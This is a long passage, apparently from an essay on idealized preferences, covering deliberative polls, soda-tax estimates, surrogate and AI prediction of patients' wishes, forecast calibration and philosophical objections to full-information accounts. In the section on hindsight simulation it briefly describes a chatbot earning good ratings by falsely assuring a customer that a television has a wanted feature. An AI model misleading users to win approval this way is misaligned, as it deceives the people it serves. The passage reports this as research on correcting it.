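Three of the five settings of an idealization procedure are therefore quite definite in the poll, which starts with real people, stops on a known date, and takes their answers from a form. The other two, the changes and the process, are partly set by the briefing materials and the schedule and partly left to the conversation.

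In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders studied a three-day poll held just before the European Parliament elections of June 2009. Compared with a control group, the participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. The control group matters because opinions could have changed for other reasons, such as the election campaign.

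Researchers can observe the participants' verdicts, but they have to predict the wider public's. That prediction depends on a transfer assumption, which random sampling makes much easier to defend than it was for Ana and the six other buyers. The sample is never perfect, though. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that people with little interest in a topic are especially likely to stay away from these events, and those people may have the most to learn.

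A few days may also be too short. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, objects that being informed involves habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire. On this view, a deliberative poll measures what people think after a short course, which could differ from what they would think after years of following politics.

### Pressure inside the groups

People in a discussion may change their minds because of a good argument, or because they want to fit in. Sanders tested five explanations for the changes in the EU poll, including better knowledge, the quality of the discussion and pressure to conform. Luskin and colleagues looked for signs of social pressure in a much larger dataset of 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, so they had 2,601 group-issue pairs.

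They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and measured three kinds of change:

- *Homogenization* is the fall in the standard deviation of the group's opinions, which measures how spread out they are.
- *Polarization* is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. If the average goes from 0.6 to 0.7, polarization is 0.1.
- *Domination* is the movement of the group's average towards the starting opinion of its socially advantaged members. Luskin and colleagues calculated it separately for men, for the better educated and for the better off, and for all three advantages combined.

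A negative number means that the group changed in the opposite way, for instance by becoming more moderate.

| | Average change | Share of cases with a positive change |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

These numbers are small. In a group of 20 with widely spread opinions, two people who each move a tenth of the scale towards the average can produce a homogenization of 0.015. The numbers are small even though the average participant's opinion moved by about 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. Luskin and colleagues also found that advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and that the advantaged moved slightly further on each of the three dimensions taken separately.

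They argue that social pressure would normally make groups more uniform, more extreme and more deferential to advantaged members. Weighing arguments wouldn't consistently shift groups in one direction, because it might moderate a group that started out too extreme but make a group more extreme if it started out too close to neutral. They therefore take the near-zero averages as a sign that the participants mostly weighed the arguments.

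This is good evidence against three worries about deliberative polls, though it applies more to this design than to discussion in general. Luskin and colleagues say that other formats, some of which ask for a consensus or a show of hands, sometimes produce strong distortions. The three measures also can't detect every distortion. If the briefing materials for Ana's town exaggerated how much the charge would reduce traffic, every group might become more favourable to it. Groups that began at 0.4 would appear to moderate and groups that began at 0.6 would appear to polarize, so average polarization might well be close to zero.

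The measures also cannot show that people moved towards what they would think with unlimited information and reflection. Luskin and colleagues call this a person's *full-consideration attitude* and say nobody ever knows what it is. They define it as the attitude that best fits the person's values and interests, and assume each person has one.

### Both methods on the same people

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied the regression method and a deliberative poll to the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects individual opinions across a range of prominent policy areas. Many of the individual changes cancelled out under both methods, so the effect on collective opinion was usually modest, though it was substantial on a significant minority of issues. The two sets of estimates were broadly similar, which Sturgis considers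 some support for both methods.

The agreement is useful because the methods have different weaknesses. The regression involves no discussion, so group pressure can't explain its results. The poll's organizers supply the information, so its results don't depend on why some people had already learned about politics. If either problem were severe, the two methods would probably have given very different answers.

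But agreement about totals is a weaker test than agreement about individuals, because errors about individuals can cancel out just as real changes do. In Ana's town, one method could predict that informed support rises to 45% because commuters change their minds, and another could predict the same total because the other residents do. Neither method also gives people the experience of living with a policy for ten years, so their agreement shows little about what people would want after that.

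### Shoppers with a dietitian's knowledge

Economists have used a similar method to estimate how much people would buy if they were better informed. In *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky studied how high a tax on sugary drinks should be, which depends partly on how much people drink by mistake. They distinguished *decision utility*, which people maximize when they choose, from *normative utility*, which they would maximize if they were fully informed and free from bias.

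Allcott and colleagues estimated the difference using purchase records from a panel of about 60,000 US households and a survey of 18,159 of them. Respondents answered 28 nutrition questions and said how far they agreed that they have sugary drinks "more often than I should". The researchers converted the replies about sugary drinks into a self-control score, from 0 for "definitely" to 1 for "not at all". Respondents also reported how much they enjoyed the taste of various drinks, leaving health aside, and how much they cared about staying healthy.

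Allcott and colleagues then used a regression to relate each household's purchases to its two scores, holding constant its tastes, concern for health, county and demographic characteristics such as income and education. Finally, they predicted what each household would buy if it had perfect self-control and a dietitian's nutrition knowledge. They call this hypothetical household the *counterfactual normative consumer*. Only the two scores change in the prediction, so a household that loves cola keeps that taste rather than taking on a dietitian's.

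They estimate that the average household would buy 31% fewer sugary drinks, which is about 48 litres a year less than the average of 156 in the data. The estimate was 37% when they used people's own reports of what they drank instead of the purchase records. The reduction was larger for households with incomes below $10,000 (37% to 48%) than for those above $100,000 (27% to 32%).

These percentages combine measurements with assumptions and value judgments:

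| Part of the estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Purchases, quiz scores and stated tastes | Measurement |
| How purchases vary with the two scores | Estimation from those measurements |
| Households that are alike in tastes and other recorded characteristics don't differ in some further way that affects both their scores and their unbiased purchases | A factual assumption |
| A dietitian's score, 0.92 on average among the 24 in the survey, counts as being informed | A choice of standard |
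| Drinking "more often than I should" is a bias | A value judgment |
| Enjoying the taste is a real preference | A value judgment |

Allcott and colleagues call the factual assumption the key weakness of their approach. It could fail if, for example, people who find sweet drinks easy to give up are also more likely to read about nutrition, and the taste questions don't capture this. An experiment could avoid the problem by teaching nutrition to people chosen at random. Allcott and colleagues cite a review that found nutrition education programmes had limited effects on what people drink. This may be because ignorance matters less than the regression suggests, because the programmes were too brief, or because people forgot what they learned.

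No experiment would settle whether a low self-control score reflects a bias. Suppose Ana finishes a late shift, drinks a cola and enjoys it, and the next day tells a survey that she drinks more cola than she should. The calculation judges what she wants by her survey answer rather than by her choice after the shift. Allcott and colleagues recognize that someone might give her answer for other reasons, such as wishing for a life in which she didn't need the sugar to stay awake. They also point out that a policymaker could give some weight to the "in-the-moment self" as well as the "future-oriented self". That policymaker would attribute less of Ana's drinking to bias, even with the same purchases and survey answers.

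The choice affects how much people pay. In their main calculation, Allcott and colleagues get a tax of 1.42 cents per ounce, about 39% of the average price. They estimate that a tax that ignored people's biases would lose nearly $1 billion a year in benefits, but they measure those benefits in normative utility. A policymaker who regarded Ana's evening cola as a reasonable choice would not count giving it up as a benefit to her.

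Averages are also less useful for shopping than for elections. As *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* notes, everyone has to live with the same public policy, so knowing how information would change opinion overall may be enough. Shoppers can each buy something different, and some wouldn't change what they buy however much they learned. The variation that a regression treats as random error may be real differences in what people like.

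A policy that corrects the average error can still make people worse off. Suppose one shopper buys 10 litres more of sugary drinks than she would if she were well informed, and another buys exactly the right amount. On average they buy 5 litres too much. If a health warning has no effect on the first shopper but frightens the second into buying 10 litres less, the average error is zero, but the second shopper is now as far from her informed choice as the first. In experiments with health labels, Allcott, Cohen and colleagues found that the labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks but may have left shoppers worse off overall by making their errors more unequal.

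## Predictions of what individuals would want

Doctors sometimes need to know what a particular patient would want when the patient can't tell them. If a woman in a coma left no instructions about ventilators, the decision usually falls to a *surrogate*, often her next of kin, who must try to decide as she would have. Ethicists call this standard *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen in her present circumstances if she were able to choose, and a normative claim that the ethical choice is to do what she would have chosen. The standard idealizes the patient only slightly, since we imagine her able to decide and informed about her condition but don't need to imagine her reflecting for long.

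### How well relatives predict

Most studies of surrogates use the same method. Researchers describe a hypothetical illness to someone still able to decide, such as a stroke that has left them in a coma for months, and ask whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. A relative separately predicts the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, nor were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

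Later work reports similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. A few of the studies it covers found that conversation helped. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, which reviews evidence on older couples, reports that such talks may only make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. A relative who becomes more confident after talking to the patient, but no more accurate, may be a worse guide than before.

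These percentages also depend on how much patients agree with one another. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* offered 200 patients a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted the answers with 96% accuracy, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been 97.5% accurate.

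Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if patients and surrogates answered independently, each at the same overall rates as before. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to what chance would produce. In the drug scenario p_e is about 0.951, so κ is only 0.18. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, κ is −0.02.

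*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance at predicting patients' preferences. That is too strong for the 2006 review, where surrogates did better than a coin toss, which would have been right half the time. The claim is nearly true for the stroke scenarios, if "chance" means guessing from what most patients want.

### Predicting a patient from other people

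If relatives' special knowledge adds so little, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a very crude one based only on the patient's prognosis. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4%. The cases were probably easier than average, since surrogates are usually right only 68% of the time, but the rule and the surrogates were tested on the same ones.

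Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Their *patient preference predictor* would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with factors such as age, education and religion, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes. Starke and colleagues built the first version to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They trained models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another added the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the respondents' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Accuracy was again measured against what people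 said they wanted at the time.

Some critics object that statistics about similar people, however accurate, are the wrong basis for deciding what happens to an individual. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose to answer this objection by training a language model on material from or about the particular patient. They had not finished testing their prototype. One attractive suggestion they discuss is to have such a system draft instructions early, while people still have the capacity to correct them. The person then checks the forecast, at least against their present views.

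### Language models as forecasters

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict someone's choices from a small sample of them. The model was given 28 of a person's choices between cancer treatments, which differed in survival, health side effects, and cost, and it predicted 20 more with about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64% with 10 sample choices and to 53%, barely better than guessing, with only 5.

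The same group then tried a case where patients vary more. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, presented in May 2026, GPT-4 predicted which of two donor kidneys each of 605 patients would take. It was 75.5% accurate when given one earlier choice by the same patient and 80.0% accurate when given five.

Both studies used synthetic patients, which the researchers generated from real patients' answers. In the kidney study, a statistical model drew a set of preferences for each one. A synthetic patient has no second thoughts and no reasons outside the model, so these results show that GPT-4 can pick up a regular pattern from examples. They are weaker evidence that it can predict what real people want, because real people can be irregular in ways that no one has modelled.

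*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found much weaker results with real respondents making moral choices. Giving language models 20 of a respondent's decisions did little or nothing to systematically improve their predictions of the rest. A small neural network fitted separately to each respondent's 20 decisions reached 82.4% in one version of the task and 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. The decisions therefore contained enough information to predict the respondent's other choices, but the language models did not make use of it. Newer models may do better, but the test was easy in one respect because the examples closely resembled the questions.

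### Measuring a copy against the person's own consistency

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, and a forecaster shouldn't be faulted for missing an answer the person wouldn't repeat. Some researchers therefore ask people the same questions twice and compare a model's accuracy with people's consistency. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which language models given interviews with particular people predicted their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to the people's own consistency after two weeks.

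*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) built simulated copies of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, the copies matched about 69% of a person's answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The reported 85% is the first number divided by the second, not the share of answers the copies matched.

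A person's consistency is a useful benchmark for forecasts, but even a ratio of 100% would leave room for improvement, because a good forecast can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose Ana answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question about commuting nine times out of ten. If she is asked twice, she gives the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while a forecaster who always predicts "yes" is right with probability 0.9.

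Two weeks is also short. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' end-of-life wishes stay the same over time, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. A copy of Ana that perfectly reproduced what she says this month would be wrong about some of what she says next year, and the errors might be on exactly the questions where experience changes people's minds.

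All of these studies test forecasts against answers that people gave without extra information or reflection, or against synthetic versions of such answers. None tests a forecast of what someone would conclude after an idealization procedure.

### When people reconsider their choices

Some economists have run short idealization procedures on individuals to learn whether people who break the usual rules of rational choice want to break them or are making a mistake by their own standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with six such rules, or *axioms*, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). One of them, transitivity, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C.

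If Ana took part, the experiment would go like this:

1. The researchers explain the rule with coloured circles and ask whether she wants to follow it. If she accepts, the rule may later choose for her, with real money at stake.
2. She chooses between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Some of the choices tempt people into breaking the rule.
3. If she breaks a rule that she accepted, the researchers show her the conflict. She can change her lottery choices, give up the rule, do some of both or leave everything as it is.

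Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't just being agreeable, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed versions, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants accepted those about 10% of the time. But people who had accepted an axiom later broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

When participants saw that their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases they left the conflict in place, still saying that they wanted to follow the axiom. A prediction that participants would change their choices to fit the axiom would therefore have been wrong slightly more often than right.

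The average also hides large differences between the axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time to test whether people revised their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its reversed version. People did so for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. Bayle and colleagues then tested this second axiom in a new online experiment with 451 participants and confirmed the original results, though with smaller effects.

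They suspect that the other axioms are harder to understand, so people don't see the problem even when someone points it out. Or people may understand some of these axioms and disagree with them. Bayle and colleagues mention experiments in which people kept violating one of the axioms after hearing the standard argument for it. Under either explanation, how the procedure presents the rule affects the verdict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that all existing methods involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

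In a shorter online study, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. Perhaps these people had made more careless mistakes or were more willing to go along with a rule on the screen. The researchers call the analysis only suggestive.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) used a similar procedure to measure how much financial risk people want to take. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices conflicted with a set of axioms, and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices fitted all but one of the axioms better. Benjamin and colleagues regard the reconsidered choices as a better measure of the preferences that should guide advice. This is plausible, but a student can remove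 an inconsistency by becoming either bolder or more cautious, and the axioms don't determine which.

Unlike the studies of patients, these experiments recorded actual verdicts. But their purpose was to find out what people would revise, not whether anyone could predict it.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Another way to improve people's judgments is to show them what might follow from a choice before they evaluate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) do this in *RLHS* (*reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*). Language models usually learn from ratings that people give as soon as they read an answer. A shop assistant chatbot can earn a good rating by assuring a customer that a television has the feature she wants, because she doesn't yet know whether it does. In hindsight simulation, the evaluator rates the answer after seeing a simulated outcome, such as the customer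 getting the television home and finding the feature missing. The chatbot learns from that rating.

Liang and colleagues report that assistants trained this way served users' goals better than assistants trained in the ordinary way on immediate ratings. Language models playing the customers supplied much of the feedback, though the researchers also tested the method with people.

The method could be adapted for Ana by having her watch a simulated month of morning drives, instead of driving for a month, before she chooses a home. This would be a new idealization procedure, distinct from procedure B. If the simulator leaves out roadworks, she will base her verdict on an easier drive. The simulation may also inform her about traffic without making her tired. Among people who do both, comparing ratings after the simulation with ratings after a real month would show how much these differences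 matter.

### Simulated reflection

A designer could also simulate Ana by building a copy of her from interviews, giving it both fact sheets and letting it reason without a time limit. The copy's conclusions might not match Ana's, because a language model also produces value judgments of its own, and its reasoning can change them.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and compared the values expressed in the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The leading models clustered in a narrow region mostly outside the range of the human groups. They conclude that a model's trained parameters, the prompt and step-by-step reasoning jointly drive the values it expresses, and they recommend reasoning as a lightweight way to shift some of those values.

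This complicates using a copy's reasoning as a stand-in for Ana's reflection. If the copy starts out favouring the house and ends up favouring the flat, it may have reached the conclusion the real Ana would reach, or it may have drifted away from her views and towards the model's usual answers. The study didn't examine copies of individuals, so it shows only that drift is a plausible explanation.

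One check would be to run the same reflection on copies of many different people. If the copies' views all shifted in the same direction while the real people's did not, the model would be the likely cause. Getting the same verdict repeatedly from one copy would not help, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that, on an emoji-choosing task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 repeated their most common answer far more often than that answer was correct.

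### How to test a forecast

A sound test has to compare a forecast with what the person really concludes. For procedure B it could run as follows:

1. Write out the procedure in full, including the starting date, the stopping point and the question on the card.
2. Ask each participant which home they want now.
3. Record a probability for each verdict, and keep it from the participants, since hearing a forecast can change the result.
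4. Run the procedure and read the cards.
5. Compare the forecasts with the cards across many people.

Participants' initial answers matter when judging a forecast because most people may not change their minds. If 80 out of 100 participants still want the same home after reflecting, a forecaster who predicts that nobody will change is right 80% of the time without having learned anything about reflection. Researchers should therefore report separately how well a forecaster did on the 20 who changed. They should also compare the forecaster's predictions with a simple average of similar people's verdicts and with the participants' own guesses about what they will conclude.

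Counting correct guesses is not enough if people are going to act on the probabilities. A forecaster is *calibrated* if things to which it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time. Suppose that 100 buyers take the trial and 60 choose the flat. Of the first 50 buyers 45 choose it, and of the other 50 only 15 do. Here are three possible sets of forecasts for the flat:

| Forecasts | Correct when picking the likelier home | Calibrated? | Brier score |
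|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everybody | 60% | Yes | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for the first 50, 0.3 for the rest | 80% | Yes | 0.15 |
| 1 for the first 50, 0 for the rest | 80% | No | 0.20 |

The *Brier score* is the average of (q − v)², where q is the forecast and v is 1 if the buyer chose the flat and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who says 0.6 for everybody is perfectly calibrated but can't tell Ana from anyone else. The forecaster who uses only 0 and 1 picks the right home as often as the best forecaster, but is completely certain even about the 20 people he gets wrong, so Ana's relatives would have no warning that she might be one of them.

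Cheng and colleagues' kidney study is a small example of such a check. GPT-4's average stated confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when its accuracy was 75.5%, and about 79 when its accuracy was 78.2% and 80.0%. That is encouraging, but a model that gave 79 as its confidence in every prediction would have produced nearly the same averages. A proper check would group the predictions by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues say that calibration needs more work.

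Testing a forecaster's calibration also takes a lot of people. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 people a 0.9 chance of choosing the flat, the number who choose it will often be anywhere from 43 to 47. Ana's verdict alone would hardly test a forecast of 0.8.

### Procedures that no one can test

For many patients, step 4 is impossible. Earp and colleagues note that a patient who has lost capacity can't confirm a prediction, and that one who dies never will. A patient who recovers can be asked, but the illness may have changed what they want. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* adds that survivors judge their treatment with hindsight. Earp and colleagues think the best available substitute is to use hypothetical scenarios and to study people who later lose capacity, comparing forecasts with what they said shortly before losing it and, for some, after recovery.

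Other procedures can't be used even with healthy people. Nobody can send Ana back to last spring to learn what she would have chosen if she had tried both homes before house-hunting. She also can't start with both the fact sheet and the trial, so a test can check her own forecast for only one of them. A procedure that would injure or addict people would be unethical, even if its result would be interesting.

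The most ambitious proposals can't be tested directly, because no person can take in every relevant fact, as Railton's informed adviser does, or reflect for centuries with unlimited computing power, like Christiano's H. Researchers could test shorter versions, lasting a day, a week and a month, and see whether forecasts for the longer ones stay calibrated when the forecaster has seen verdicts only from the shorter ones. If they do, that would justify some confidence in forecasts for two months. Extending that confidence to a thousand years would require assuming that people go on changing in the same ways, and no one could check that by running the procedure.

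## Whether reflection leads to a single answer

A forecast of what Ana would want after a thousand years of reflection assumes there is one result to forecast, or at least one set of probabilities. The two-month trial ends with a definite result, a word on a card. Many longer procedures rely on *full information*, meaning that the person knows everything relevant about the lives open to them. Between 1988 and 1995, several philosophers argued that full information doesn't determine what the person would want.

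### Facts have to come in some form

Suppose the drive from the house takes 45 minutes each way. Somebody could give Ana that number, tell her that it adds up to 375 hours over 250 working days, or show her a film of the road on a wet November evening. Ana may react differently to each of these, even though the drive is the same.

*Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) raised this problem for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person pictures the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. The same fact can be vivid in words, numbers or pictures, and people's desires respond to the form as well as to the fact. The therapy could therefore leave the same person with different desires, depending on which form somebody chose. Showing Ana every version wouldn't remove the problem, because five films and one number would probably affect her differently from five numbers and one film.

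According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, Loeb also worried that learning enough information could take lifetimes, and that people's judgments of what is good might keep changing as they learned more. Brandt limits the facts to those available in the person's own day, but Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend too much on the date. For example, a heavy smoker in 1920 might have still wanted to smoke after learning everything then known about smoking. It seems wrong to conclude that smoking was good for him but would be bad for someone with the same body and tastes today.

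### Lives that one mind may be unable to compare

To be fully informed about a life, a person arguably has to know what living it is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers how an ideal adviser could learn this. Reading about each life would not be enough if some things can be learned only through experience. The adviser could instead live each life in turn and remember them all, but memories of the earlier lives would change what the later ones are like. For example, an Amish farmer's experience may depend partly on not knowing what else the world offers, and an adviser who remembers ten years as a stockbroker can't have that experience.

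In Sobel's other option, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This makes the adviser's experience of each life closer to that of someone actually living it. But the adviser may have judged the same life differently at different times, and there has to be some way to combine those judgments into one ranking.

Gwern thinks Sobel asks too much, because his argument needs an adviser who never makes mistakes, and no agent with any moral system could meet that standard. *Against utilitarianism* also describes Stephen Campbell's reply that a rough ranking is enough, because people manage with rough rankings in ordinary life, even of ice cream flavours. These replies work well if the adviser is only a source of evidence about what is good for someone. They help idealizing subjectivism less, because on that view there is no independent ranking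 for the adviser to get slightly wrong.

Rosati argues that the adviser may be impossible. Her argument, as Norlin (1995) reconstructs it in a review, goes roughly like this:

1. What is good for a person is what her fully informed self would have her pursue.
2. That self must fully appreciate each of the lives she could lead.
3. Appreciating some lives takes a particular kind of personality. A life of sympathetic attention to others requires sensibilities that a life of resolute obtuseness would choke off.
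4. The adviser must therefore be able to take on very different personalities.
5. To prefer one life to another, the adviser also needs a personality of her own.
6. Somebody changeable enough to appreciate every life would have no such personality left.

Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is easier because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes. Step 6 is the most doubtful part of the argument. People who emigrate or leave a religion often compare their old life with their new one, though perhaps not impartially. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati and, according to Gwern, argues that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate different viewpoints. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that one is impossible.

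Rosati has a separate objection that applies even if the adviser is possible. She argues that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and a person may not care what her adviser wants. Suppose someone who lacks empathy hurts people by pointing out their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand that hurt, but the adviser's wishes may not move someone who has none.

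Norlin points out that both objections target accounts on which the person knows everything about her options. An account that required her to know only as much as she could might escape them. Murphy (1999) makes a similar suggestion in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* and quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". If that's true, more information could at some point make a person a worse judge of what suits her.

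Even if an ideal adviser is possible, it might not give a single answer. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) imagines a woman called Greenie who wants health, friends and interesting work, and above all to protect the environment. She could become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. If one fully informed self can understand all these lives, it may find them equally good. If no single self can, Greenie has several ideal selves, and each recommends a different life. Some of these selves might horrify one another, since her desires don't rule out one of them becoming an eco-terrorist.

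One way to choose between these selves is to pick the one most like the present Greenie. Horne objects that there are several ways to measure likeness, such as counting the values she keeps or weighing them by strength. He also asks why resembling her present self should matter so much, when the reason for idealizing was that her present self is often mistaken.

### The order of experiences

A result is path dependent if it changes with the order in which information and experiences arrive. Pure learning shouldn't have this property. If e₁ and e₂ are two pieces of evidence that are independent given a hypothesis θ, Bayes' rule gives

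p(θ | e₁, e₂) ∝ p(θ) × p(e₁ | θ) × p(e₂ | θ)

and the product is the same whichever comes first. So if the order of two experiences affects Ana's verdict, then either she isn't updating as Bayes' rule requires, the first experience changes what the second can teach her, or the experiences change what she values.

In a simple model of the third possibility, let v measure how much Ana prefers the flat, from −1 (strongly prefers the house) to 1 (strongly prefers the flat). v starts at −0.4. Each month she grows more attached to the home she is living in, which moves v halfway from its current value to that home's end of the scale.

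| Order | Start | After one month | After two months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, then flat | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.15 | Flat |
| Flat, then house | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.35 | House |

She lives in the same two homes for the same length of time, but the result depends on the order. Continuing to alternate wouldn't help, because her score would approach 1/3 at the end of every month in the flat and −1/3 at the end of every month in the house, so she would always choose the home she had just lived in. Her views might settle if each month affected her less than the one before, but a longer procedure doesn't guarantee this.

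Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy keeps the order of cases from affecting people's moral judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they compared 324 philosophers with 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics. Participants judged hypothetical cases online, in different orders. In one kind of case, a person can save five people from a runaway rail car by diverting it towards one other person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push somebody into its path. People who judge the pushing case first tend to judge diverting the car more harshly.

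The order effects were about as large for the philosophers as for the other two groups. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked the philosophers about general moral principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats harming someone as a means differently from harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. Some may have adjusted their principles to fit judgments they would have made differently if they had seen the cases in another order.

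Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked at reflection more directly in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They used trolley cases and a choice between two programmes against a deadly disease, with the programmes described to some participants in terms of lives saved and to others in terms of deaths. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of wording or of the order of the cases. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

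These experiments are good evidence that expertise and a short pause don't remove order effects. They provide much less evidence about long reflection, because the participants thought about each case for only minutes and nobody showed them how their answers would have differed in another order. Many people might revise their answers if they learned this, but a designer who expects reflection to remove order effects still needs evidence that it does.

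### Learning and being altered

Carlsmith imagines *galaxy Joe*, a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, which is full of tiny mirror-like machines with intricate patterns of light bouncing off them. The machines compute something Carlsmith has no concept of. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

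If Carlsmith went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe, he would agree with galaxy Joe. He can't tell whether he would agree because the procedure would show him something precious or because it would turn him into an alien. Idealizing subjectivism gives him no independent standard for deciding.

Two of Carlsmith's other cases are closer to ordinary life. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now regards this as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading the novel she would say that it had opened her eyes. In the other, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to consider such experiences the highest good. They may have learned how good bliss is or become addicted to it.

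One possible test, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any content. Someone who could talk people into anything looks more like a manipulator than a teacher. But people also grow attached to whatever town they were born in, and few of us consider that brainwashing. The test can also miss cases like the novel, which may convert people only because of what it says.

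Changing the order of experiences is another possible test, with similar limits. If a person ends up with different values depending on whether they read the novel before or after a year of volunteering, something more than ordinary learning may be going on. But if the novel converts every reader whenever they read it, the order makes no difference. Everyone whose procedure includes the novel will then agree, and their agreement won't show whether they gained an insight. Carlsmith worries that some idea might take over every version of him on the way to full information.

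### Spread and indeterminacy

A procedure that can end in different verdicts may still have a definite probability of reaching each one. If a fair lottery decides which home Ana tries first, the model in the table gives each home a probability of 0.5.

Now suppose nobody holds a lottery, and Ana's family asks what she would choose "if she lived for a month in each home". The question leaves a condition unspecified, as with the choice between driving in January and in June, and no fact about Ana determines the odds of each possibility.

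Philosophers' theories of the word "would" help to explain this. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both consider the possible worlds most similar to the actual one in which the "if" clause is true. On Stalnaker's account, "if she had done the trial, she would have chosen the flat" is true if she chooses the flat in the closest such world. If several worlds are equally close, and she chooses the flat in some and the house in others, the sentence is neither true nor false. On Lewis's account, what follows "would" must hold in all the closest worlds, so here "she would have chosen the flat" and "she would have chosen the house" are both false, and it is true only that she might have chosen either. Neither account gives the family a single answer in such a case.

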